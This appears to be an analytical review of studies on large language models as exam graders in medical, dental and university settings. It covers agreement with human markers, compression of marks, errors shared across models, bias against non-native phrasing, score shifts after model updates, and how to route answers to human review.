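The agreement figures describe the total score, half of which is for clarity and language. A model and a dentist probably agree more easily on whether a sentence is clear than on whether a treatment is right. The ICC of 0.87 may therefore overstate how well DeepSeek-3 judges periodontology.

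### How many answers the dental results rest on

The published confidence intervals are much wider than they should be for 2,358 answers. DeepSeek-3's scores were on average 0.18 points above the experts', with a 95% confidence interval from −0.22 to 0.59. For ChatGPT-4, the average difference was 0.16, with an interval from −0.58 to 0.89. The check below is this report's own calculation from the paper's figures.

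The width of such an interval depends on how much the differences between two sets of scores vary. Their standard deviation (SD) follows from the SD of each set, s₁ and s₂, and the correlation r between them:

SD of differences = √(s₁² + s₂² − 2 r s₁ s₂)

The experts' scores had a standard deviation (SD) of 3.9. ChatGPT-4's scores had an SD of 4.3 and a correlation of 0.64 with the experts' scores, so the differences between the two sets of scores had an SD of √(15.2 + 18.5 − 21.5) = 3.5. DeepSeek-3's scores had an SD of 3.6 and a correlation of 0.872 with the experts' scores, so the differences had an SD of 1.9. For n answers, the 95% confidence interval should extend 1.96 × (SD of the differences) / √n on each side of the average difference.

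| | SD of differences | Expected half-width, 2,358 answers | Published half-width | Number of answers that would give the published half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | 3.5 | 0.14 | 0.73 | about 88 |
| DeepSeek-3 | 1.9 | 0.08 | 0.40 | about 87 |

Both intervals are about five times too wide. Each student wrote nine answers, and a student's answers are probably similar, but accounting for that could make an interval at most three times wider, so it can't fully explain the excess width.

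Other figures in the paper also fit a total of 93 answers better than 2,358. The percentages of small, moderate and large errors all correspond to whole numbers of answers out of 93 (for example, 7.5% is 7 answers and 26.9% is 25). The wrong-category rates near the pass mark fit 11 and 17 answers out of 33. The paper gives a p-value of 0.004 for the difference between the two models' error sizes. The same percentages would give a p-value of about 0.001 with 93 answers, but below 10⁻⁷⁰ with 2,358.

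The paper does not explain the gap or make clear how many answers each result covers. If it was about 90, the uncertainty range for the ICC would be roughly 0.81 to 0.91 for DeepSeek-3 and 0.50 to 0.75 for ChatGPT-4, so DeepSeek-3 would still be clearly better overall. But if only 33 answers were near the pass mark, the range for the error rate there would be about 20% to 50% for DeepSeek-3 and 35% to 68% for ChatGPT-4. Because these ranges overlap, DeepSeek-3's advantage on the answers that matter most would be uncertain.

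### A panel whose members agreed closely

The experts in the Sorbonne study agreed with one another more closely, so they set a higher standard. Sidali and colleagues had two liver and gut specialists and a radiologist grade all 902 answers, then grade them again at least three months later. QWK between any two doctors was 0.90 to 0.92. The doctors' agreement with their own earlier scores was 0.85, 0.90 and 0.98, so one specialist agreed more closely with the other two doctors than with their own earlier scores.

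The reference score was the score that at least two of the three doctors gave in the first round. Six models graded the same answers between July and September 2025, and five of them did so twice.

| Model | QWK with the doctors, run 1 | Run 2 | QWK between its own two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o3 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
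| Mistral Pro | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.54 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.29 | 0.31 | not given |

The study's "GPT-4o3" is probably OpenAI's o3. Claude Sonnet 4 was off by an average of 0.06 to 0.07 of a mark, the equivalent of a half-mark error on about one answer in eight. GPT-4o was off by an average of 0.37 to 0.39, the equivalent of a half-mark error on about three in four.

Sidali and colleagues fairly describe the two best models as near human level, but their comparison slightly favours the models because it measures them against the doctors' majority score and the doctors against one another. A fourth doctor as good as these three would be expected to agree with their combined score at about 0.94. Claude Sonnet 4 falls a little short of that.

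The two best models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o3, had their worst results on four of the five questions where the doctors agreed least. These questions did not have the longest or the most varied answers. Sidali and colleagues suspect that the questions were imprecise or the grading guidance incomplete. If they are right, a school could find many of the questions that models are likely to grade poorly by having two people grade a small sample first.

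That check would not catch every problem. Bolgova, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models as graders of medical short answer questions*, had three faculty members and five models grade 804 answers in anatomy, histology, embryology and physiology. The experts' kappa with one another averaged 0.69, ranging from 0.57 on the question that divided them most to 0.87 on the one where they agreed most. The highest kappa between any model and the experts was 0.61, from Claude. DeepSeek nearly matched the experts on the question that divided them most, with a kappa of 0.53, but no model came close on the question where they agreed most. The experts evidently shared a clear idea of the right answer to that question, and the models did not apply it.

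### When the experts' own scores vary

A language model can agree with each of two experts more than they agree with each other. *Using Pretrained Large Language Models for AI-Driven Assessment in Medical Education* (Cole, Duncan and Cole, 2025) reports this result from the US military's medical school, where 165 students wrote about moral injury, the lasting distress of having done or witnessed something that violates one's moral beliefs. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the rubric from six articles on the subject, and ChatGPT-4o then scored the answers. Its scores had a reliability of 0.77 with one experienced educator and 0.68 with the other, compared with 0.57 between the two educators.

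A merely good grader would give the same pattern, so this doesn't show that the model was the best grader of the three. If each educator's score is the answer's true quality plus random error, and those errors are independent and similar in size, a perfect grader would correlate with each educator at √0.57, or about 0.75. ChatGPT-4o's average was close to that, at 0.73. But this calculation assumes that the model's scores agreed with the educators' only because all three reflected the quality of the answers. If all three gave higher scores to long answers, for instance, the model would agree with both educators without judging moral injury well.

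The standard was even weaker in Jung, Lu and colleagues (2025), *How Model Size, Temperature, and Prompt Style Affect LLM-Human Assessment Score Alignment*. Two raters with medical expertise scored 83 conversations between 21 German medical students and fictional patients, using eight items on a 1–5 scale, with an ICC of only 0.45. GPT-4o's agreement with the human scores ranged from 0.41 to 0.57, depending on its settings, so it agreed with the raters about as well as they agreed with each other. Matching that level of agreement would not be enough for an exam that decides who graduates.

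Jung and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper version, with four combinations of settings. The four sets of scores agreed with one another at 0.60 to 0.81, but their agreement with the human raters was below 0.20. A school that trusted the scores because they matched across settings would have been badly misled.

In the surgical oral-board pilot by Huang and colleagues, the surgeons' scores were hardly usable as a standard. Six models supplied the answers, and the same models and three uncalibrated senior surgeons scored them from 0 to 3. Cronbach's alpha, which here measures how consistently the graders ranked the examinees, was 0.70 for the models and −0.92 for the surgeons. The negative value means the surgeons tended to rank the examinees in opposite orders. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen by chance with only three graders.

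The pilot paper reports that pairs of model graders agreed on pass or fail 62% of the time, and pairs of surgeons 52% of the time. It counts a 2 or a 3 as a pass, but its figures don't fit that rule. Only 14 of the 162 scores were below 2, so at least 83% of all pairs should have agreed, but the paper gives 56% for the nine graders together. The figures would fit if only a 3 counted as a pass. About 60% of the scores were 3s, and two graders who gave passes at random at that rate would agree 52% of the time. On that reading, the surgeons agreed no more often than chance, and the models slightly more often. The pilot shows how badly uncalibrated examiners can disagree, but it can't show whether a model matches calibrated ones.

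Practical exams (OSCEs) at the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center provide the clearest sign that agreement depends on the human graders. In *Large Language Models for Medical OSCE Assessment*, Shakur, Holcomb and colleagues (2024) used software to transcribe 2,027 recorded encounters from 2019 to 2022. Several models then scored one item, whether the student had summarised the patient's history aloud.

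| Year of exam | Students with full credit from human graders | GPT-4's kappa with human graders |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 88.8% | 0.42 |
| 2020 | 70.2% | 0.56 |
| 2021 | 70.1% | 0.87 |
| 2022 | 67.3% | 0.88 |

GPT-4 was the same model throughout, and kappa also rose for the other leading models in the same years, so Shakur and colleagues conclude that the human graders had changed their approach. The lopsided scores of 2019 could also have lowered kappa that year, but they can't explain the jump from 2020 to 2021, when the share of full-credit scores barely changed. A researcher with only the 2019 recordings would have concluded that GPT-4 was a mediocre grader, while one with only the 2022 recordings would have concluded that it was excellent.

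### Trained scoring of very short answers

Automatic scoring comes closest to experts on answers that are only a few words long. NBME was working on scoring such answers automatically before general chatbots became common. In *An experimental comparison of multiple-choice and short-answer questions*, Mee, Pandian and colleagues (2023) wrote that automated scoring had made it practical to replace multiple-choice questions with short-answer questions in large, high-stakes exams.

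One of NBME's systems appears in Suen, Yaneva and colleagues (2023), *ACTA*. A typical answer is a diagnosis, such as "plantar fasciitis", and is either correct or incorrect. The difficulty is that students misspell, abbreviate and rephrase the same idea in many ways. The system works as follows:

1. Experts score a sample of answers to each question.
2. A small language model turns every answer into a list of numbers. Training adjusts the model until answers with the same score have similar lists and answers with different scores do not.
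3. The system compares each new answer with the scored ones and finds the most similar.
4. If the similarity is at least 0.95, the new answer gets the same score. Otherwise a person grades it.

Suen and colleagues tested the system on 71 questions whose answers four judges had graded with pairwise kappas of 0.89 to 0.92. They set aside about 2,500 answers for testing. The system left 734 of these to people when trained on 20% of the full dataset, and 172 when trained on 80%. With the larger training set, its F1 score on the answers it graded itself, which falls if it credits wrong answers or rejects right ones, dropped from 0.99 to 0.97. Marking every answer correct would have given an F1 score of 0.79.

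Clauser and colleagues report similar results for a larger sample of more than 35,000 answers to 71 questions from a high-stakes test for medical students. Their system, which also uses a language model, agreed with human scores on 97% to 99% of answers, depending partly on how many scored answers it was trained on. If about 65% of the answers were correct, as in Suen and colleagues' sample, this agreement would correspond to a kappa of roughly 0.93 to 0.98.

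These results are weak evidence of how well Claude or ChatGPT would grade an essay. The NBME system was trained on scored answers to the same question, assigned one of only two scores and could leave an answer unscored. Suen and colleagues also intended people to review every candidate near or below the passing standard.

### Why the results vary so much

The choice of model matters a great deal. At the Sorbonne, the same answers and instructions produced a QWK of 0.90 from one model and 0.29 from another. But the same model can also do well in one study and badly in the next. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, is the best example:

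| Study | What GPT-4o scored | Agreement with human graders |
|---|---|---|
| Sidali and colleagues | Short answers on liver and gut medicine | QWK 0.29–0.31 |
| Jung and colleagues | Eight aspects of taking a patient's history | ICC 0.41–0.57 |
| Cole and colleagues | Written answers on moral injury | 0.68 and 0.77 |
| Stadler and colleagues | Six aspects of a clinical summary statement | Same score on 58–67% of ratings |
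| Shakur and colleagues | One item in exams from 2021 and 2022 | Kappa 0.80–0.81 |

The measures are not interchangeable, and OpenAI updated the model over time, but the gap between the top and bottom rows is far too big for the choice of statistic to explain.

The poor Sorbonne result may partly reflect how Sidali and colleagues prompted the model. They put many students' answers to a question into one prompt, and some questions had up to 208 answers, whereas Stadler and colleagues sent each statement separately. A weaker model could lose its place in a long list or let one answer affect the score of the next. Mistral Pro's low agreement with itself would fit this explanation, though Sidali and colleagues did not test it.

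**Answer length** seems to matter less than the amount of judgement the scoring requires. The best results come from answers of a few words, but at the Sorbonne, agreement had no clear relationship with the minimum length of a full-mark answer. At Ain Shams, DeepSeek-3 did about equally well on questions that tested recall, application and evaluation, with ICCs of 0.88 to 0.91, while ChatGPT-4's ICCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.62. ChatGPT-4 was more sensitive to how students wrote. Its average error was 1.7 points on concise answers, 2.4 on wordy ones and 4.0 on disorganised or badly reasoned ones, while DeepSeek-3's stayed between 1.0 and 1.4.

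The rubric determines how much the grader has to work out alone. *ChatGPT for automated grading of short answer questions in mechanical ventilation* (Jade and Yartsev, 2025) covers 557 answers about patients on breathing machines, written by 215 students on an online postgraduate course. One checklist item gave a mark for each of four named ways to help a patient breathe, while an evaluative item gave up to 4 marks for explaining how the evidence supported the student's choice of rescue treatment. The intraclass correlation between ChatGPT's marks and human graders' marks was between 0.16 and 0.21 for checklist items and no higher than 0.07 for evaluative ones.

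Even the checklist results were poor, and overall agreement was the lowest in any of these studies. The single-rater ICC was 0.09, and 63% of grades differed from the expert's by more than 1 point out of 10. ChatGPT's scores were 1.34 points lower on average, although its five sessions agreed closely with one another. (The paper calls the model ChatGPT 4o but gives its technical name as gpt-4-turbo, an earlier model.) Only one expert's grades were compared, so it is unclear whether the model graded badly or the expert graded unusually. The rubric may also have relied on intensive-care doctors' knowledge without spelling it out, such as what makes an answer "strong" rather than "excellent".

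Giving a model the experts' rubric does not reliably improve its grading. Bolgova and colleagues had each model grade once with its own criteria and once with the experts'. Using the experts' criteria improved the grading for some combinations of model and question and worsened it for others.

In the clinical summary study, models generally did better on yes/no items than on items scored 0 to 2. Stadler and colleagues compared the models' scores for 122 student statements with scores that two experts had agreed on after practising on 25 samples. Given only the rubric and the case, Claude Sonnet 4 almost always agreed with the experts on whether a statement identified the patient (Gwet's AC1 of 0.99). Its agreement was only 0.41 on whether the student had turned raw details into medical concepts, and 0.33 on the use of precise descriptive terms such as "acute" or "radiating". However, Claude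 reached at least 0.80 on the overall rating, the most subjective item. Mistral 7B, the smallest model, had the highest agreement on descriptive terms but did little better than chance on whether the patient had been identified.

**The prompt** helped most when it showed the model how experts had reasoned. Stadler and colleagues measured how often each model gave exactly the experts' score:

| Model | Rubric only | Three scored examples with reasons |
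|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 76% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 67% |
| Mistral 7B | 48% | 60% |

The weaker performers gained about 10 points, while Mistral Large hardly changed. The team had refined the prompts mainly on Mistral 7B, which might have favoured Mistral Large too.

Telling GPT-4o to think step by step, without any examples, made no difference. That may be because the final prompts also told the models to output only the scores, so they could not write out any steps.

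At the Sorbonne, by contrast, agreement was not clearly better on questions with more examples in the prompt. The study covered only 12 questions, so it could have missed a moderate effect. Its examples were also all correct answers, with none that earned half marks.

Jung and colleagues found that telling the models to act as experts, a common technique, made their scores more generous and worsened agreement with the human scores. They had expected it to improve agreement. With the small model at its lower temperature setting, the instruction raised scores by about 0.27 points on the 1–5 scale. Hassanein and colleagues also told their models to act as expert dental educators, but did not test a prompt without that instruction.

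### What newer models might change

Most of these figures describe models from 2024 and 2025. The newest are GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Huang and colleagues tested in early 2026, and much stronger models have come out since. In 2024, Grévisse found that GPT-4 gave lower grades than medical teachers did and agreed with them only moderately. That result may not hold for current models.

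Newer models are not always better graders. At the Sorbonne, GPT-5 agreed with the doctors less than the earlier GPT-4o3 did. He and colleagues tested 2026 models on software-engineering ratings and found no consistent improvement over older ones.

Stronger models will probably make fewer errors of knowledge, such as rejecting an unusual but valid treatment. They are less likely to improve where the rubric is vague or the experts apply an unwritten rule, because they would still lack the information they need. Results also vary between runs of the same model. GPT-4o3's agreement with the doctors was 0.82 on one run and 0.89 on the next, with nothing changed, so a school that tested a new model only once could easily mistake a difference of that size for progress.

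## Systematic errors in model scores

Averaging several scores removes most random errors, but an error that every model makes stays in the average. The best evidence of such errors comes from general higher education, not professional schools. In *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had three models mark 761 psychology degree assignments by students at Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan University and Nottingham.

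The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and their prompts contained no graded examples. The assignments included exam essays, coursework, research reports and case studies. All already had an official mark on the UK's 0–100 scale, where below 40 is a fail and 70 or more is a First. The researchers used 153 assignments to choose the prompts and tested the models on the other 608.

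Each assignment had only one official mark, so nobody knows how far a second marker at the same university would have disagreed with it. This uncertainty affects how nearly all the results should be read. In older studies of UK degree marking that Corsi and colleagues cite, correlations between two markers mostly lay between 0.47 and 0.93.

### Compression towards the middle

All three models gave marks that were too close together. They overrated weak assignments and underrated strong ones:

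| Official mark | Average error of the models |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | +11.6 |
| 50–59 | +2.9 |
| 60–64 | −1.7 |
| 65–69 | −3.9 |
| 70 and above (First) | −11.9 |

On average, when two official marks differed by 10 points, the models' marks differed by only 2.5 to 3. On that trend, the models would give about 53 to an assignment officially failed with a 35, and about 64 to one that earned a 75. The 53 is a rough estimate because only Manchester Met had any fails. Cut scores in professional exams are often towards the bottom of the range, where this compression turns fails into passes. The models in the dental study also overrated incorrect answers.

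Some of this pattern would appear even with a perfect grader, because a very high official mark is partly due to luck. If two human markers' scores correlated at 0.6, a perfect grader's marks would rise by only 6 points for every 10-point rise in the official mark, and the grader would appear to underrate Firsts by about 5 points. Even at a correlation of 0.47, the rise would be 4.7 points, well above the models' actual rise, so the compression is real, though probably smaller than it appears in the table.

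In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tested this more directly. Twelve models scored 2,377 school essays from Brazil and the United States. Each American essay had scores from two trained raters. Sunkavalli sorted these essays by one rater's score and measured the models' errors against the other's, so a lucky score from the first rater did not affect the measured error. Compression remained on two of the four sets of American essays, was absent on one, and reversed on the fourth, a set of long narratives. It seems common but not universal, so a school would have to check for it in its own exam.

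*Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme earlier case from Italy. Five models scored 67 essays from a master's course in psychology out of 30. The human scores ranged from 19 to 30, but Claude 3.5's average over three runs was at least 28 for every essay.

The average level of the marks is less predictable than their compression. The models in the UK study marked about 1.5 to 3.6 points too low overall. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026) covers a paper that found the opposite.

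### Different results at each university

Agreement with the official marks was moderate at Cambridge and poor at Manchester Met:

| QWK with official marks | Cambridge | Nottingham | Manchester Met |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.609 | 0.345 | 0.282 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.493 | 0.409 | 0.334 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.484 | 0.378 | 0.318 |
| Best average of the three | 0.616 | 0.420 | 0.345 |

By this measure, GPT-5.4 was the best single model at Cambridge and the worst at the other two universities, so Nottingham would have picked the wrong model if it had chosen based on Cambridge's results.

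Compression explains only a small part of the gap. More than half of Cambridge's marks were in the 60s, where the models did best, compared with 36% of Manchester Met's. The average error was 3.1 points higher at Manchester Met than at Cambridge, and Corsi and colleagues found that the different mix of grades accounted for only 0.4 of those points. Even among assignments with official marks in the 60s, the average error was 5.4 points at Manchester Met and 2.4 at Cambridge. The models may have judged the quality of Manchester Met's assignments less well, or its human marks may have been less consistent. We can't tell which, because each assignment had only one official mark.

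The researchers also tried 27 prompts, which combined three choices:

- how much of the rubric to include
- whether to tell the model how grades were usually distributed, with or without a warning about compression
- whether to ask for a mark directly, after considering each criterion, or after choosing a grade band

No prompt was best for every model or every university. The prompt that worked best for Gemini overall ranked 18th out of 27 at Cambridge, although that ranking is noisy because it used only 27 assignments. Warning the models that they tend to compress marks improved none of them and made Claude slightly less accurate.

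Surprisingly, the full rubric made no real difference to Claude or GPT and increased Gemini's average error by 1.26 points. This is awkward for an exam body, which must be able to say that candidates earned their marks by meeting the published criteria. If a model marks equally well without the criteria, its marks are probably based mostly on a general impression of quality.

This may not apply to every rubric. University rubrics describe quality in broad terms, such as "excellent range and command of material", but a rubric that lists the exact points a candidate must make, as NCBE's do, gives a model facts it might otherwise lack.

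The scoring format can also affect whether a full rubric helps. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) compared full rubrics with prompts that gave little more than the scale and the names of any separate traits. For the best model, Llama 3.1 70B, the full rubric raised QWK from 0.53 to 0.60 when each essay got one overall score, but lowered it from 0.32 to 0.24 when each essay got six separate scores.

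### Length, vocabulary and sentence structure

A model's marks can also match human marks for the wrong reasons. Corsi and colleagues measured 33 surface features of each assignment, including its length, range of vocabulary, readability and spelling errors. The models' combined marks correlated reliably with 20 of these features, and the human marks with five. The features and the university each assignment came from together explained 38.5% of the variation in the combined marks, but only 11.1% of the variation in the human marks. They explained between 32% and 37% of the variation in single models' marks.

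This is weaker evidence of superficial marking than it first appears, because human marks also vary through inconsistency, which lowers their correlation with everything. A one-unit rise on the scale for length and density of information went with a similar gain in marks from both groups, 0.98 from humans and 0.84 from the models.

The credit given for length is a problem because the models compressed differences in overall quality. They gave only about a quarter as much credit as the humans did for a difference in quality, but nearly as much for length, so length influenced the models' rankings of students more than it influenced the humans' rankings.

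Sentence complexity was the only group of features associated with higher marks from the models (0.34 marks per unit) but not from the humans (0.01). This difference is not firmly established, because the 95% confidence interval for the human estimate extends to about 0.34.

### Why averaging several models does not help

All three models erred in the same direction on 63.4% of the assignments. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on only 18.8%, given how often each model marked too high or too low.

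Suppose an assignment deserves 75. Three models share an error of −10 and have separate errors of +3, −1 and −2. Their marks are 68, 64 and 63, which average 65. The separate errors cancel out, but the shared 10-point error remains. Adding more models with the same shared error would not remove it.

More generally, if k models are equally accurate and the correlation between any two models' errors is ρ, the typical error of their average is:

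error of the average = error of one model × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

If three models' errors were independent, averaging their scores would cut the typical error by 42%. In the UK study, the correlations between the models' errors were 0.90 to 0.93, which implies a cut of about 3%. The actual cut was close to this. The root-mean-square error, which gives large errors extra weight, fell from 9.5–9.6 points for the single models to 9.3 for their average.

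*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports that a committee of five models was slightly less accurate than the best single model at marking 771 physics exam questions from Durham University. The committee's average error was 21.6% of the available marks, compared with 20.2% for the single model.

Agreement between models is also weak evidence that their scores are right. The three models in the UK study agreed with one another most at Manchester Met, where they matched the official marks least. In *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment* (Jukiewicz, 2025), 18 models graded 6,081 answers from a programming course. Most had an intraclass correlation above 0.8 with the models' majority grade, but none exceeded 0.47 with the teachers' grades.

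Another possible explanation is that the official mark is wrong, which would make three accurate models all seem to err in the same direction. Jukiewicz raises this possibility, since teachers may be tired or lenient. Corsi and colleagues tried to isolate the shared errors by holding the official mark constant, and the models' errors still correlated at 0.74 to 0.78. But the same correlation would appear if the models had all responded to something the marker had missed.

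A second, independent human mark for each assignment would help distinguish between the two explanations. In the study by Bolgova and colleagues, for example, the models did poorly on the question where all three experts agreed most, a result that is hard to blame on the experts.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) extends the finding to decision models, whose errors correlated with those of language models, including across vendors. Possible causes include a tendency in the models to avoid top scores and disagreement among the human raters, but the data could not distinguish between them. Whatever the cause, a second model is a weak check on the first, so a rule that sends work to a human only when two models disagree can miss errors that both models make.

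### What a simple correction can fix

If a model is consistently 4 points too harsh, a school can add 4 points to every mark. Compression is harder to correct. The obvious remedy is to stretch the marks away from their average until they are as spread out as the human ones, but this stretches the model's mistakes as well. Here are six invented assignments, with the marks stretched by half around an average of 60:

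| Assignment | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human mark | 50 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 70 |
| Model's mark | 56 | 56 | 64 | 56 | 64 | 64 |
| Stretched mark | 54 | 54 | 66 | 54 | 66 | 66 |

Stretching reduces the error on A and F from 6 points to 4, but increases it on the other four from 4 points to 6. QWK improves from 0.54 to 0.58, but the average error rises from 4.7 points to 5.3. With a cut score of 55, the model's original marks include one false pass (A) and no false fails. The stretched marks include no false passes and two false fails (B and D).

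Corsi and colleagues found the same trade-off with Claude's real marks:

| Claude Opus 4.6 | QWK | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Original marks | 0.393 | 7.39 |
| 3.9 points added | 0.459 | 6.71 |
| Stretched to match the human marks | 0.491 | 7.58 |

In the same study, when a model put two assignments 10 points apart, their official marks differed by roughly 7 to 8 points on average. The gaps between the models' marks were therefore already slightly larger than their accuracy justified. Much of the compression in the marks occurs because the models cannot reliably tell good work from bad, and rescaling cannot supply the missing information. This may be why telling the models to use the full scale did not help.

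### First language and writing style

A systematic error is worse if it falls mainly on one group of candidates. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, tested this by changing the style of an answer and keeping its content the same. They wrote answers to 20 essay questions, then made three altered versions of each. Two models scored all the versions from 1 to 10, with instructions to ignore grammar, style and informal language. The table shows the average number of points lost, with the effect size (Cohen's d) in brackets:

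| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 (4.25) | 1.20 (2.29) |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 (2.30) | 0.90 (2.92) |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 (1.19) | 0.30 (0.64) |

These effect sizes are unusually large, partly because d here is the average penalty divided by how much the penalty varied between essays. A large d means nearly every essay lost a similar amount. The penalties were small or absent in mathematics and programming, which suggests questions with clear right answers are less prone to this error. The experiment was small and did not test whether human graders would also have penalised the altered essays. It tested informal English but no recognised dialect.

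In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026), a model trained on graded essays scored 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The writers had 11 first languages, and human raters had put each essay in a low, medium or high band. Within the same band, the model scored speakers of European languages 0.21 to 0.33 points higher than speakers of East Asian languages on a 5-point scale. German speakers scored 0.55 standard deviations above the average for their band, and Korean and Japanese speakers scored 0.34 below it.

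Gayed does not call this proof of bias, because the bands are wide and German speakers might write better essays within each one. The study's figures support that explanation. Ranking the 11 languages by the model's offset gives almost the same order as ranking them by the share of essays that humans put in the high band (a rank correlation of about 0.96), as one would expect if the model were detecting real differences in quality within the bands. This doesn't rule out bias, but the penalties in the controlled experiment are better evidence of it.

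Models may also infer a writer's identity from the text and score differently because of it, so removing names from scripts would not prevent this bias. Corsi and colleagues cite earlier research in which essay scores varied with gender, race and first language, and the bias was strongest when the model guessed the writer's background correctly.

### When the model changes

A model that repeats the same errors is at least predictable. When Corsi and colleagues had each model mark 165 assignments five times, each gave almost identical marks every time (ICCs of 0.97 to above 0.99). But a new version can make different errors.

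Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Brazilian essays, which have a maximum score of 1,000. All five changes shifted the average score:

| Change of model | Shift in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

A school that moved from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two exams would have seen scores fall sharply even if its students were just as good. Checking correlations with human scores would have done little to reveal the change, because they were between 0.47 and 0.56 for all 12 models, even though the most lenient model gave scores 219 points higher on average than the harshest. Scoring the same 20 essays with the old and new versions was usually enough to detect the four larger shifts, but detecting the smallest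 took about 100 essays. Schools may not be able to avoid the problem by keeping an old version, since one model became unavailable during the study.

Recalibrating a model's scores after an update may correct the average without restoring individual results. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had older and newer versions of three models score research proposals. After an update to one Mistral model, 59% of the proposals in its top 30% were different. That is probably an extreme case, because 93% of the scores were identical, so tiny changes could reorder the ranking. Still, recalibrating the new scores corrected the average but almost none of the differences between individual proposals. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), which compares 20 models as reviewers of scientific papers, recommends checking any score threshold against current human decisions for each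 new version, and an exam body should do the same with a cut score.

### Whether local examples or fine-tuning solve the problem

The UK study arguably tested the models at a disadvantage, because its prompts contained no graded scripts and nobody had trained the models on each university's marking. Corsi and colleagues wanted to test the models' own ability to judge work, and they point out that staff usually use these models without graded examples. Their design is reasonable for research, but a school only needs accurate marks, whatever method produces them.

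Local data help, as the clinical summary study and NBME's trained systems showed, but Kucia and colleagues argue that a school can often skip fine-tuning, because a small set of human-marked essays is enough to estimate and correct a consistent offset in the model's scores.

Sunkavalli tested that kind of correction at a cut score of 600 out of 1,000, using 100 human-marked essays and a particularly harsh model:

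| Share of all essays | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| False fails | 56% | 10% |
| False passes | 1% | 16% |
| Total wrong decisions | 57% | 26% |

This is a big improvement for the students, but about a quarter of the decisions were still wrong, and most of those were now false passes.

Fine-tuning did not remove compression either. Gayed's model, trained on 480 graded essays on two topics, performed well on eight new topics, with a QWK of 0.70. Yet it placed 42.3% of the low-band essays and 27.0% of the high-band essays in the medium band. Some of these essays were probably borderline, where a half-point difference changes the band. A larger or more varied training set might reduce compression, but fine-tuning would also teach the model any bias in the human marks.

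Choosing good examples for a prompt is difficult. Corsi and colleagues cite experiments in which changing only the order of the examples moved a model from near its best performance to little better than chance. A school with a few dozen marked scripts could easily choose examples that work well on those scripts but badly on the next exam.

Failing scripts are likely to be the scarcest. If 5% of candidates fail, a sample of 100 scripts will contain about five fails, which is very few for teaching a model where the cut score lies or for checking that it has learned. In the UK study, all five of Cambridge's Third-class assignments happened to fall in the test set, leaving none for choosing prompts and corrections. A professional school could collect failing and borderline scripts from several years, but experts would need to re-mark them to the current standard.

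## Using score disagreement to decide what a human reviews

Even after correction, a model gets many decisions near the cut score wrong, so a school that uses one has to choose which answers a person also reads. The usual method is to compare two scores and set a disagreement threshold, the largest gap that the school accepts without further review. There are four main ways to arrange this:

| Arrangement | What the school compares | Human readings per answer | Errors that nobody sees |
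|---|---|---|---|
| A human and a model both score, and a large gap goes to another human | The human's score and the model's | 1, plus the share flagged | Errors that the human and the model both make |
| A human scores and the model only checks | The human's score and the model's | 1, plus the share flagged | Errors that the human and the model both make |
| The model scores first and humans read selected answers | The model's score and the cut score, or some other rule | Only the share selected | Any wrong score outside the selection |
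| Several models score and their gaps trigger review | The models' scores | Only the share flagged | Errors that the models all make |

When a human and a model both score, the final mark is often the average of the two, but if the model only checks the human's mark, that mark stands. This choice can change the result even when the gap is too small to trigger a review. Suppose the cut score is 6, the human gives a 5, the model gives a 6, and a 1-point gap doesn't require review. The average is 5.5, which rounds up to a pass, but the human's mark is a fail. Models tend to overrate weak work, so a licensing exam is safer if the model's score doesn't count towards the result.

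If one person grades each answer now, adding a model as a second grader or checker adds work, because somebody also has to read the flagged answers. It saves time only where two or more people already grade every answer. Schools save much more time if no human reads most of the answers, but then many more errors can go unnoticed.

### What two graders can miss together

Suppose two graders each get 10% of pass/fail decisions wrong, and a third person reviews every answer on which they disagree. If their errors are independent, exactly one of them is wrong on 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of answers, and the third person reviews all of these. Both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of answers, but nobody reviews these because, with only two possible decisions, the graders agree.

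Errors are rarely independent, because some answers are misleading to everyone. If each grader has an error rate of p and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then:

share missed (both wrong) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

share flagged (one wrong) = 2(1 − ρ)p(1 − p)

| Correlation between errors | Flagged | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 5.5% |
| 0.9 | 1.8% | 9.1% |

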